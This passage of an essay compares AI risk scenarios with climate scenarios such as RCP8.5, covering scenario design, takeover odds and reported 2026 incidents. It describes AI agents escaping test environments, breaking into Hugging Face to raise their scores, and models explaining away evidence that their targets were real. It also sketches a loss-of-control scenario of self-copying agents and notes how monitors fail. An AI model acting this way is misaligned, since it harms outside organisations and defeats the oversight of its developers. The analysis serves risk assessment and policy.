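The number of bad futures in a set depends partly on what its authors think readers need. CFG left out worlds in which anyone can download a powerful AI model but no large-scale misuse follows, because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. It did not consider these worlds unlikely. Someone who estimated the odds by counting CFG's scenarios, as some people did with the IPCC's scenarios of 2000, would overestimate the danger of misuse.

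For its 2023 set, the British team combined the extremes of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations, and removed the incoherent ones. Experts then voted to choose the five most diverse and informative scenarios from a shortlist of 13. In 2026 the team added Augmented Growth, an economic boom with mostly secure AI, to give a more balanced picture. Balance is a reasonable aim for a workshop, but including a boom for that reason isn't evidence of how likely one is.

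Some of the judgements about plausibility are also debatable. CFG discarded every combination in which the American and Chinese governments race for strategic dominance before AI can automate AI research, which removed 128 of the 512. CFG reasoned that AI would not become a national security priority without that kind of rapid progress, but governments might start racing because they expect such progress.

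A set of scenarios is most useful for comparing causes if only one thing changes between them. In Dean's fast branch, an American company decides how quickly to proceed, superintelligence arrives within months, and people lose control of it. In the slow branch, China takes the lead, the two countries sabotage each other, and China ends up with a superintelligence it can control. Dean warns that he does not think China is more likely to prevent an AI takeover. He expects slow progress both to favour China and to leave more time for safety work. But the speed, the winner and the policy all change together, so readers cannot tell which of them saved humanity. To separate speed from nationality, he would need at least two more branches, a fast Chinese win and a slow American one.

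Hobbs and colleagues avoid this problem by varying only what AI can do in their scenarios, so other researchers can combine them with any assumptions about laws or safety. Anyone studying loss of control has to add such assumptions, because an obedient system and a misaligned one could have the same capabilities.

### Current policy, no policy and rollback

CFG claims in its summary that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because wider use of existing AI alone would change work and culture. This is convincing if business as usual means a world in which little changes. CFG's slowest scenario is Plateau, and even in its milder ending, AI coding assistants, research tools and companions each have tens of millions of users.

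But a government can keep its policies the same while technology transforms the economy. A current-policy scenario would describe that world, and CFG's argument is no reason to omit one. CFG's own stories mix changes in policy with changes in technology. In the other ending of Plateau, for example, a research collective removes the safeguards from a powerful public model, hackers exploit the unguarded versions, and America, Europe and China then ban the publication of large models. To judge what such a ban would achieve, a minister would need the same story without it.

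The British set is better for this purpose because it assumes no intervention by the British government, so ministers can add a policy to each scenario and discuss what would change. Taken literally, however, the assumption excludes even laws already in force, an ambiguity long familiar from climate baselines. It also applies only to Britain. In Augmented Growth, Britain's allies agree on safety standards, so the scenario includes a good deal of policy from other countries. The report's warning that AI could cause potentially existential harm "without government intervention" therefore rests on a deliberate assumption about Britain and is not a prediction that its government would fail to act.

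*AI 2040* comes closest to a current-policy case with its Plan D, in which companies race to superintelligence and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide by a Japanese consultancy, reports that all five authors who gave estimates considered Plan D the most likely plan (Hamamoto, 2026). Plan D still differs from a current-policy case because it is defined by how companies behave rather than by which laws apply.

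No set has a proper rollback case like CMIP7's High, in which governments abandon rules they already have. In CFG's Unstable Pause, a serious AI incident slows the race and competition eventually revives it, but the scenario itself introduces the restraint that is later lost. *AI 2040* mentions a Plan E, in which companies spend less than 1% on safety. A government that wants to know what it would lose by repealing a disclosure law or ending export controls has to write its own scenario.

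### Why most sets have no odds

CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided to concentrate on the decisions that lead to each future. Hobbs and colleagues gave none because of the uncertainty, and the Government Office for Science put them outside the scope of its report. Climate researchers have made similar arguments, with the same weakness that readers will guess the likelihoods themselves. CFG itself calls non-disruptive scenarios "unlikely" in its key takeaways, which is a judgement about probability without a number that anyone could check.

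Even if the authors wanted to assign probabilities to the British scenarios, doing so would be hard. They write that the real future will include elements of each scenario and could move from one to another, but probabilities can add up to 100% only if the outcomes don't overlap. It would be much easier to assign probabilities to the OECD's four rates of progress, once someone had drawn exact boundaries between them.

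*AI 2040* is the exception. The next table uses figures from Hamamoto's guide. The middle column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen, and the last column gives Lifland's estimate of the risk if the United States attempts that plan from early 2029.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 28% |
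| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 55% |
| C: leading company gives up some of its lead | 10–20% | 60% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 75% |

A minister needs separate estimates like these for each policy. Weighting the five plans by the midpoints of the middle column gives an overall chance of a takeover of about 61%. A newspaper that printed only that figure would hide the difference between 28% and 75%, which is the whole argument given for Plan A.

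Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. The authors disagree widely about Plan D, with estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover ranging from 10% to 55%. For Plan A the range is 70% to 81%, so even the highest estimate for the race is below the lowest for the slowdown. That makes the ranking more credible than any single number, though all the estimates come from the people who designed and recommend Plan A.

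Their odds also depend on how broadly they define the plan. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report a 5% to 20% chance of Plan A "or something like it", compared with 3% to 15% in the table. They also report that he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. This is lower than Lifland's 28%, but the two figures may not describe the same event, since some takeovers could leave most people alive.

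### Names, data and expiry dates

Names such as CMIP7's High and Medium describe a path without praising or condemning it. The OECD's names come closest to this, though "Progress Continues" could sound like the expected future, as "Medium" does. CFG wanted memorable names and chose "Decentralised mayhem" and "Silicon blackmail", which prompt an emotional reaction before readers have seen the assumptions. Someone who sees the title "AI 2040" after "AI 2027" could easily think that the team has moved its forecast by 13 years, when 2040 is the date that would result from a treaty.

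Most of the sets include some numbers. Hobbs and colleagues score AI on nine scales, from language to robotics. *AI 2040* goes further and models computing power, growth and employment, but its text keeps changing, so people who quote it need to state the version. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario 8% of Americans have jobs in 2036–37. Hamamoto, using the version available in October, gives an employment rate that falls to 17% in 2038. The figures may come from different versions or use different definitions, but readers can't tell from the two summaries alone.

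None of these sets has a planned date for replacing or retiring it, although some of the scenarios are already outdated. In CFG's Plateau, progress has stalled by late 2026, but METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. The OECD's Progress Stalls assumes that AI in 2030 is roughly as capable as it was in October 2025, and AI has already passed that level. Progress could still stall, but both scenarios would need a new starting point, as the lowest climate scenario did.

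The British government has at least shown that it will replace its scenarios. But it developed the earlier set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, in 2023 and did not publish it until April 2025. That is a long delay for AI. According to the government, the length of software tasks that AI could complete in about half of attempts rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

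The AI Futures Project revises its views fastest. It tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter, and it has publicly graded its old predictions. Updating a forecast doesn't change the published scenario, however, so someone who reads only the scenario will miss later revisions. *AI 2040* puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation, but Hamamoto reports that less than a month after publishing it, the team wrote that it might be better to start with domestic rules.

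### What a shared set would add

Dozens of climate centres run the same emissions through different models, so if one model produces more warming than another, the difference must come from the models. AI forecasters can't make that comparison. METR's simple model put near-complete automation of AI research in about 2032, and the AI Futures Project's more complicated one has given other dates. Unless both teams start from the same inputs, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from their equations and how much from inputs such as future computing power.

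CFG has published some of what such a comparison would need. For each scenario, it estimated the computing power used in each year's largest training run. This initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in the fastest scenario, and growth slows later. Another team could enter those figures into its own model. CFG also gave yearly scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of how well AI does AI research, but it chose the scores to fit its stories, so a forecaster who used them as inputs would be assuming what the model was supposed to calculate.

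A shared set could start with one small data file per scenario, containing yearly spending, computing power, numbers of researchers and the rules in force. One group would use the files to calculate when AI automates research, another what happens to wages, and a third how many cyberattacks get through. The British set is meant to be a shared baseline across government, but its scores are too vague for these calculations. While a capability score of 5 is enough to start a discussion among officials, two economists using it to forecast wages would probably assume very different AI systems.

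### A loss-of-control scenario in full

The following specification is an illustration, and all its probabilities are invented.

- Name: High Automation, 2026 Rules.
- Evidence used: events up to 1 December 2026.
- Outcome: by the end of 2029, AI agents copy themselves from their developer's computers to others, and for at least 30 days nobody can stop or correct them.
- Intended use: to test whether a government could find and isolate the copies. It is not a forecast of the most likely future.
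- Assumed policy: laws already passed take effect on schedule, with no new laws or treaties and no deliberate slowdown.
- Probability: 0.4% to 7% if that policy assumption holds.
- Review date: 1 June 2027. The scenario expires on 31 December 2027 unless its authors renew it.

Three assumptions drive the result.

| Assumption | Chance if the earlier assumptions hold | Sign that it is becoming less plausible |
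|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, AI does nearly all the research at one or more developers | 40–80% | AI still makes progress less than twice as fast at the end of 2027 (Lifland and colleagues estimated 1.7 times in November 2026) |
| Misaligned agents there copy themselves to outside computers before anyone stops them | 10–30% | Outside testers plant agents with hidden goals, and the developers' monitors catch at least 99% of them in time |
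| Nobody regains control within 30 days | 10–30% | In unannounced drills, authorities and cloud companies find and isolate every copy of a harmless test program within three days |

Multiplying the three low figures gives 0.4%, and multiplying the three high ones gives 7.2%, which is 18 times as large. Disagreement about when AI will automate research accounts for a factor of two, and the other two assumptions account for a factor of three each. Better evidence about monitoring or containment would therefore narrow the range more than another forecast of the date.

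If the drills go well and the authors lower their estimate of the third chance to between 3% and 10%, the total falls to between 0.1% and 2.4%. If the copies keep escaping in the drills, the authors should raise that estimate. A drill with a harmless program can't show how a clever adversary would behave, so even a perfect result should not bring the estimate close to zero.

The same specification can be used to estimate the effect of a law. If a law requiring outside testing halved the second probability and changed nothing else, the total would also halve, to between 0.2% and 3.6%. This estimate would be published as a separate scenario with a different policy assumption, so that readers don't mistake the lower figure for the risk without the law.

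The scenario has an expiry date because people tend to keep using scenarios after the evidence no longer supports them, as they did with RCP8.5. Someone would have to check the three signs and defend the scenario again before planners could use it in 2028.

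## Where the comparison between climate and AI holds and where it fails

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company's computers. Over the next three months, different commentators called this the first real loss of control over AI, a marketing stunt or an ordinary human error. Much of this dispute resembles the one over RCP8.5. But evidence about AI arrives much sooner than evidence about the climate of 2090, and the companies that sell AI hold most of it.

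### The 2026 incidents

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it over a weekend. It had gone to the police without knowing whose agents they were. Five days later, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models escaped the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and took information that raised their scores. The immediate damage was limited.

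The known facts changed on 26 August, when OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings, as Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents attacked, but METR found that about 700 had done so over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI had also missed several chances to notice what its agents were doing, the earliest in late May.

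Anthropic had similar trouble. In July it searched 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The company first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew that reading. It now thought its models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, in the worst case explaining away considerable evidence that the targets were real. It also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. A configuration mistake can't explain every case, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions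 another incident in which British government testers had deliberately given a model internet access.

OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents under the European definition, since for days nobody was reliably directing them. It did not lose control under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because it stopped the agents once it noticed. The incidents are good evidence for the early steps of a catastrophe scenario, in which models escape containment and developers are slow to notice, but weak evidence for the later steps. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in its own cases.

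People who agreed on most of these facts still disagreed about whether to call the models "rogue". Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected the word in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*. He compared the models to a dog that is told to fetch a ball, finds the garden gate open, and gets one from the park. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* concedes that the AI was in some sense doing what it was told, but still calls it misaligned and rogue. Buckley denies that the models had an agenda of their own, but *The Hugging Face Incident* uses "rogue" in a sense that doesn't require one. Like "business as usual" in the climate debate, the term is short enough for a headline but too vague to settle the disagreement.

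### What the two disputes share

In both fields, people leave out the conditions behind a finding as they repeat it. OpenAI had removed some of the models' usual safeguards for the test, and a reader who hears only that "AI hacked a company" will probably overestimate the danger from the version on her phone. But critics can make too much of the missing safeguards, because their removal doesn't explain why the test environment failed to contain the models.

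Opponents also quote corrections. Writing for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) presented a new report as showing human error and no rogue AI attack (*New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure*). But an incident can be both. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that a company can be responsible for its models and still not fully control them. Alarmed readers also had corrections to quote in this case, since METR's count and Anthropic's second reading both made matters look worse. President Trump could have found bad news in the climate revision too, because the new scenarios gave up on holding warming to 1.5C without a significant overshoot.

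The coverage clearly shows the pressure to be vivid. Newport's collection of early examples includes the Wall Street Journal's "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and an Associated Press joke about *The Terminator*. Later examples went further. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, quotes a policy expert who saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the agents' messages and a congressman who described "kamikaze agents".

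Overstating one danger doesn't make up for neglecting another. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told top executives they were worried about poor monitoring of the tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the releases on time. Campaigners were already warning the public of extinction in those months, but their warnings did not get the tests monitored. The two errors also harm different people, so neglecting one risk doesn't compensate those harmed by exaggerating another. Burgess and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 100 million coerced abortions under China's one-child policy, which exaggerated forecasts of overpopulation helped to bring about.

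### Physics without an AI equivalent

Physicists can calculate how much energy a given amount of carbon dioxide traps and compare the result with long temperature records. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post from the time of the 2023 pause letter, lists this advantage first among the reasons AI may be the harder problem. METR has since made some progress in measuring capability by the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, but no accepted equation converts that length into the chance that people lose control.

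That weakens one defence of extreme scenarios. Physicists can still use a mislabelled RCP8.5 run, but an AI scenario that starts from an extreme assumption has no tested model behind it, so there may be little left to reuse if the assumption is rejected. For the same reason, agreement among AI forecasters would be weaker evidence than agreement among climate models. The case for publishing assumptions is stronger for AI, however, because they determine nearly all of the outcome in an AI scenario.

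The comparison holds better for the effects on society. Climate researchers also lack an accepted model of how a failed harvest brings down a government, so Kemp and colleagues' research agenda on how damage spreads applies to AI almost unchanged.

### Catastrophe in the tail or near the centre

The world is very unlikely to reach RCP8.5's level of forcing by 2100, but some people who work on AI safety give an AI takeover far higher odds. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, cites estimates of 20% and 40%, and quotes the physicist Max Tegmark putting loss of control at "definitely over 90%" if companies can keep launching superintelligence without anyone's approval. Dahlgren adds that most people in AI safety are more moderate than the best-known pessimists, and the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%.

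The main lesson of RCP8.5, that nobody should present an extreme case as the expected one, doesn't fit the first group well. An author who thinks takeover is 60% likely is right to call it the outcome she expects. Critics should dispute her estimate, since she has labelled it correctly. Calling it a "tail risk" to sound respectable would be the opposite error, the toning down that Brysse and colleagues found among climate scientists. But she needs to make clear that the expectation is her own, because many of her colleagues don't share it.

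### Months instead of decades

Temperature measurements in 2015 could not show which RCP the world was following, whereas the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 within weeks of the year's end. This faster feedback strengthens the case for grading AI scenarios and giving them expiry dates, and it removes most of the excuse for leaving a bad label in use for eleven years.

Evidence that arrives quickly is not yet settled, however. In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, published two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Combs (2026) considered both possibilities. At that point, the reported number of agents was still wrong by a factor of several hundred. Someone who formed a view that week and read nothing further would have had the basic story right but the scale badly wrong. Climate assessments take years, which gives people time to find mistakes.

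The early checks also cover only a scenario's early steps. act65 (2025) argues in *Why AGI is not like climate change* that most global problems get easier to cooperate on as the damage becomes visible, but that with AGI the visible consequences come too slowly or not at all. The 2026 incidents count somewhat against this, because they were visible and nobody died. But a forecast of takeover can't be confirmed in time to be useful, even if its author predicted coding benchmark results accurately.

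### A handful of developers

*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that AI might be the more tractable problem because climate change involves billions of emitters, while AI involves "a handful of frontier labs" and a dozen or two states that matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead describes the actors in AI as more diverse than those in climate. Both could be right if the first counts only those who build the most advanced systems. The number of actors that matter for AI could also grow. The Chinese company Moonshot has released the weights of its Kimi K3 model, as Platformer notes, so others can run it on their own computers.

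While there are only a few leading developers, trends are a less reliable guide for AI than for emissions. No single household or power company can change global emissions much. In *AI 2027*, humanity's fate depends on one committee's 6–4 vote, and although the vote is fictional, a few executives could decide to slow AI development. Scenario writers therefore have to say what those few people do. The small number of decision-makers also strengthens an objection that was weak for climate, that a forecast can change what it describes, because the people able to slow AI could all read the same forecast.

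### Warnings from the seller

For a long time few people in the fossil fuel industry admitted that warming was a problem, whereas many AI developers say openly that their technology could be dangerous. Second Thoughts counts this as an advantage for AI safety. But a warning about a product's power can also help sell the product. Live Science points out that OpenAI's account served as both a warning and marketing, and Buckley advised separating the technical evidence from the "marketing narrative". Higgins accuses journalists of repeating "AI company ad copy".

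Some readers told Platformer's columnist that the incident was a stunt. He compared them to climate deniers who say scientists are in it for the money, and disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The stunt theory fails because Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI claimed it. It is still reasonable to suspect that OpenAI's account is slanted, though it could be slanted in either direction. OpenAI gains if people think its models are brilliant, but it also has to worry about regulators and possible lawsuits.

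Outsiders have more trouble checking claims about AI incidents than claims about the climate. Temperature records are public, and the agencies that collect them are outside the coal industry, whereas AI developers hold most of the evidence about incidents involving their own systems. Laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so according to Booth, OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose this incident. METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how far the intruders got. Higgins takes this as a reason to treat METR's conclusions with caution, while Jackson and Ford call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Neither side can answer the questions METR left open without more data, so independent access matters more here than it did in the RCP8.5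 dispute, where critics could read the coal assumptions.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 Jonathan Shanklin and two colleagues reported the hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. The layer is slowly recovering and should return to its 1980 state over Antarctica by about 2066. Someone who looked only at the outcome might decide that the chemists had exaggerated.

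Anyone whose forecast fails can say that the warning worked, so the claim needs evidence, which scientists have for ozone depletion. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and in that simulation about two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Scientists could also run the model with real emissions and compare the result with measured ozone. CFC production fell, chlorine in the air peaked and declined, and the ozone responded roughly as expected. The evidence that policy prevented RCP8.5 is much weaker.

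A conditional forecast makes the misreading harder. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years without strict safety standards and 3% with them, while a sceptic gives 3% and 0.3%. A reader trusts them equally, and ten years pass without a catastrophe. If governments never adopted the standards, her confidence in the alarmed forecaster should fall from 50% to 42%. If they did, it should fall only to 49%. In that case, the quiet decade is almost no evidence about who was right, and the alarmed forecaster can't claim it as a success either.

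This works only if everyone can tell whether the condition held. CFC production could be measured in tonnes, but "strict safety standards" is so vague that a forecaster could later decide a minor law had met the condition and prevented catastrophe. A specific rule, such as outside testing before release, would work better. Newman's team could also simulate the world that was avoided, which AI forecasters can't do. The nearest substitute is a record of what the safeguards caught. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. Another type of monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

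Ozone is also an unusually favourable case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, available substitutes and financial help for poorer countries. AI has no such consensus, and Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever become cheaper than unsafe AI, the way solar power became cheaper than coal.

### Lessons other writers have drawn

Earlier comparisons focus more on campaigning and policy than on scenarios. *Second Thoughts* recommends patience, hopeful messages and organisations that build relationships with politicians over many years. It also expects AI to move faster than the climate, possibly much faster, which is in tension with its advice to be patient. The post treats most AI harms like tenths of a degree of warming, each a little worse than the last, but makes an exception for the point at which AI could escape human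 control. If that point exists, "every fraction matters" is a poor slogan for AI, because the last step would matter far more than the others. Nobody knows where that point is, so it can't serve as a target either.

*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had alarmed people, warns of polarisation. As the evidence for human-caused warming grew firmer, about half of the American public became more sceptical of it. The post suggests that people may adopt the beliefs of those around them, and cautions that speakers who sound too certain give listeners an easy reason to dismiss them. This is one historical case, and the post notes that its causes are unclear. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends borrowing from climate policy and public health because AI increasingly shows feedback loops, cascading effects and tail risks. The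 resemblance seems real, but it doesn't show which climate practices worked.

Two lessons in *Notes from the other existential risk* bear more directly on scenarios. Climate campaigners long treated adaptation as surrender, and in 1992 Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness". The essay warns that AI safety advocates could make the same mistake, and quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Preparing hospitals and banks for AI failures would help in many scenarios, including mild ones, but would do little to prevent extinction. The essay also notes that many campaigners saw China as wrecking climate talks, and that China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. China is still the largest emitter, so its solar production doesn't justify trusting it without verification.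 But *AI 2027* casts China as the rival that steals a model, and planners should also test a scenario in which it cooperates.

According to the same essay, restraint is harder to argue for in AI because nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. This somewhat understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which heated homes and made much of the world rich. But most of AI's promised benefits are still to come, so they are as speculative as the catastrophes. An analyst who compares a pause with a race has to estimate both, including how many patients would die waiting for a treatment that AI might have found sooner.
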